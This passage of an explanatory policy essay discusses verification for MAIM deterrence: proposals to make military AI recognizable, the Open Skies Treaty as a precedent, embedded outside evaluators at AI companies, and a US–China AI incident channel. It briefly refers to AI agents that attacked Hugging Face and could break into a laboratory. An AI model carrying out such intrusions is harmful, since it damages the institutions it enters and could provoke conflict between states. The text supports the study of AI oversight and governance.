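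Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree to make military AI recognizable, for instance by running it on separate hardware or adding technical watermarks. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the United States and the Soviet Union once deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. The missiles became easy to tell apart from the rockets after governments moved them into underground silos to protect them. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to markets.

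This would help states negotiate over AI weapons, but it would do little for MAIM, because a commercial laboratory could begin a recursion without using anything military. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach AI milestones at nearly the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly public. If so, states would have less reason to threaten sabotage.

### The Open Skies Treaty

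Hendrycks and colleagues compare the openness they want with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed planes over one another's territory to photograph military sites. President Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, and the Soviet Union rejected it as a form of spying. NATO countries and former members of the Soviet bloc signed a treaty in 1992, after the Cold War, and it took effect in 2002.

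The Open Skies Treaty balanced transparency and security fairly well. Members agreed on which cameras the planes could carry, officials from the observed country flew on board, and every member could buy copies of the pictures. Countries without good satellites gained the most from the treaty.

The United States and Russia both left the Open Skies Treaty as relations between them worsened. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and left in November 2020. It also claimed that Russia appeared to be using pictures from treaty flights to plan missile strikes on American and European infrastructure, which is the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. Russia left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. The other members have continued without them.

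The precedent offers limited support for MAIM. The rivals signed the treaty 37 years after it was proposed, and only after their relations had improved. MAIM needs openness while rivals still threaten each other. Aerial photographs could also show a data center's cooling towers but not what its chips were computing.

### Evaluators and talks since September 2026

American companies have begun to accept more outside scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On September 29, both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a voluntary White House accord that calls for outside auditors but has no legal force.

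Embedded evaluators are the closest thing so far to Scher's resident auditors, and they might be able to tell whether people still directed a laboratory's research. But a foreign government would have no particular reason to believe evaluators invited in by an American company. To reassure Beijing, the evaluators would need to share some findings abroad and probably include people China trusted. Chinese laboratories would have to offer something similar in return.

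On September 25, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. Neither arrangement, as announced, gives inspectors access to a data center.

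The incident channel could still prevent some mistakes. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for American sabotage. Washington would now have a direct way to explain what had happened, though Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it.
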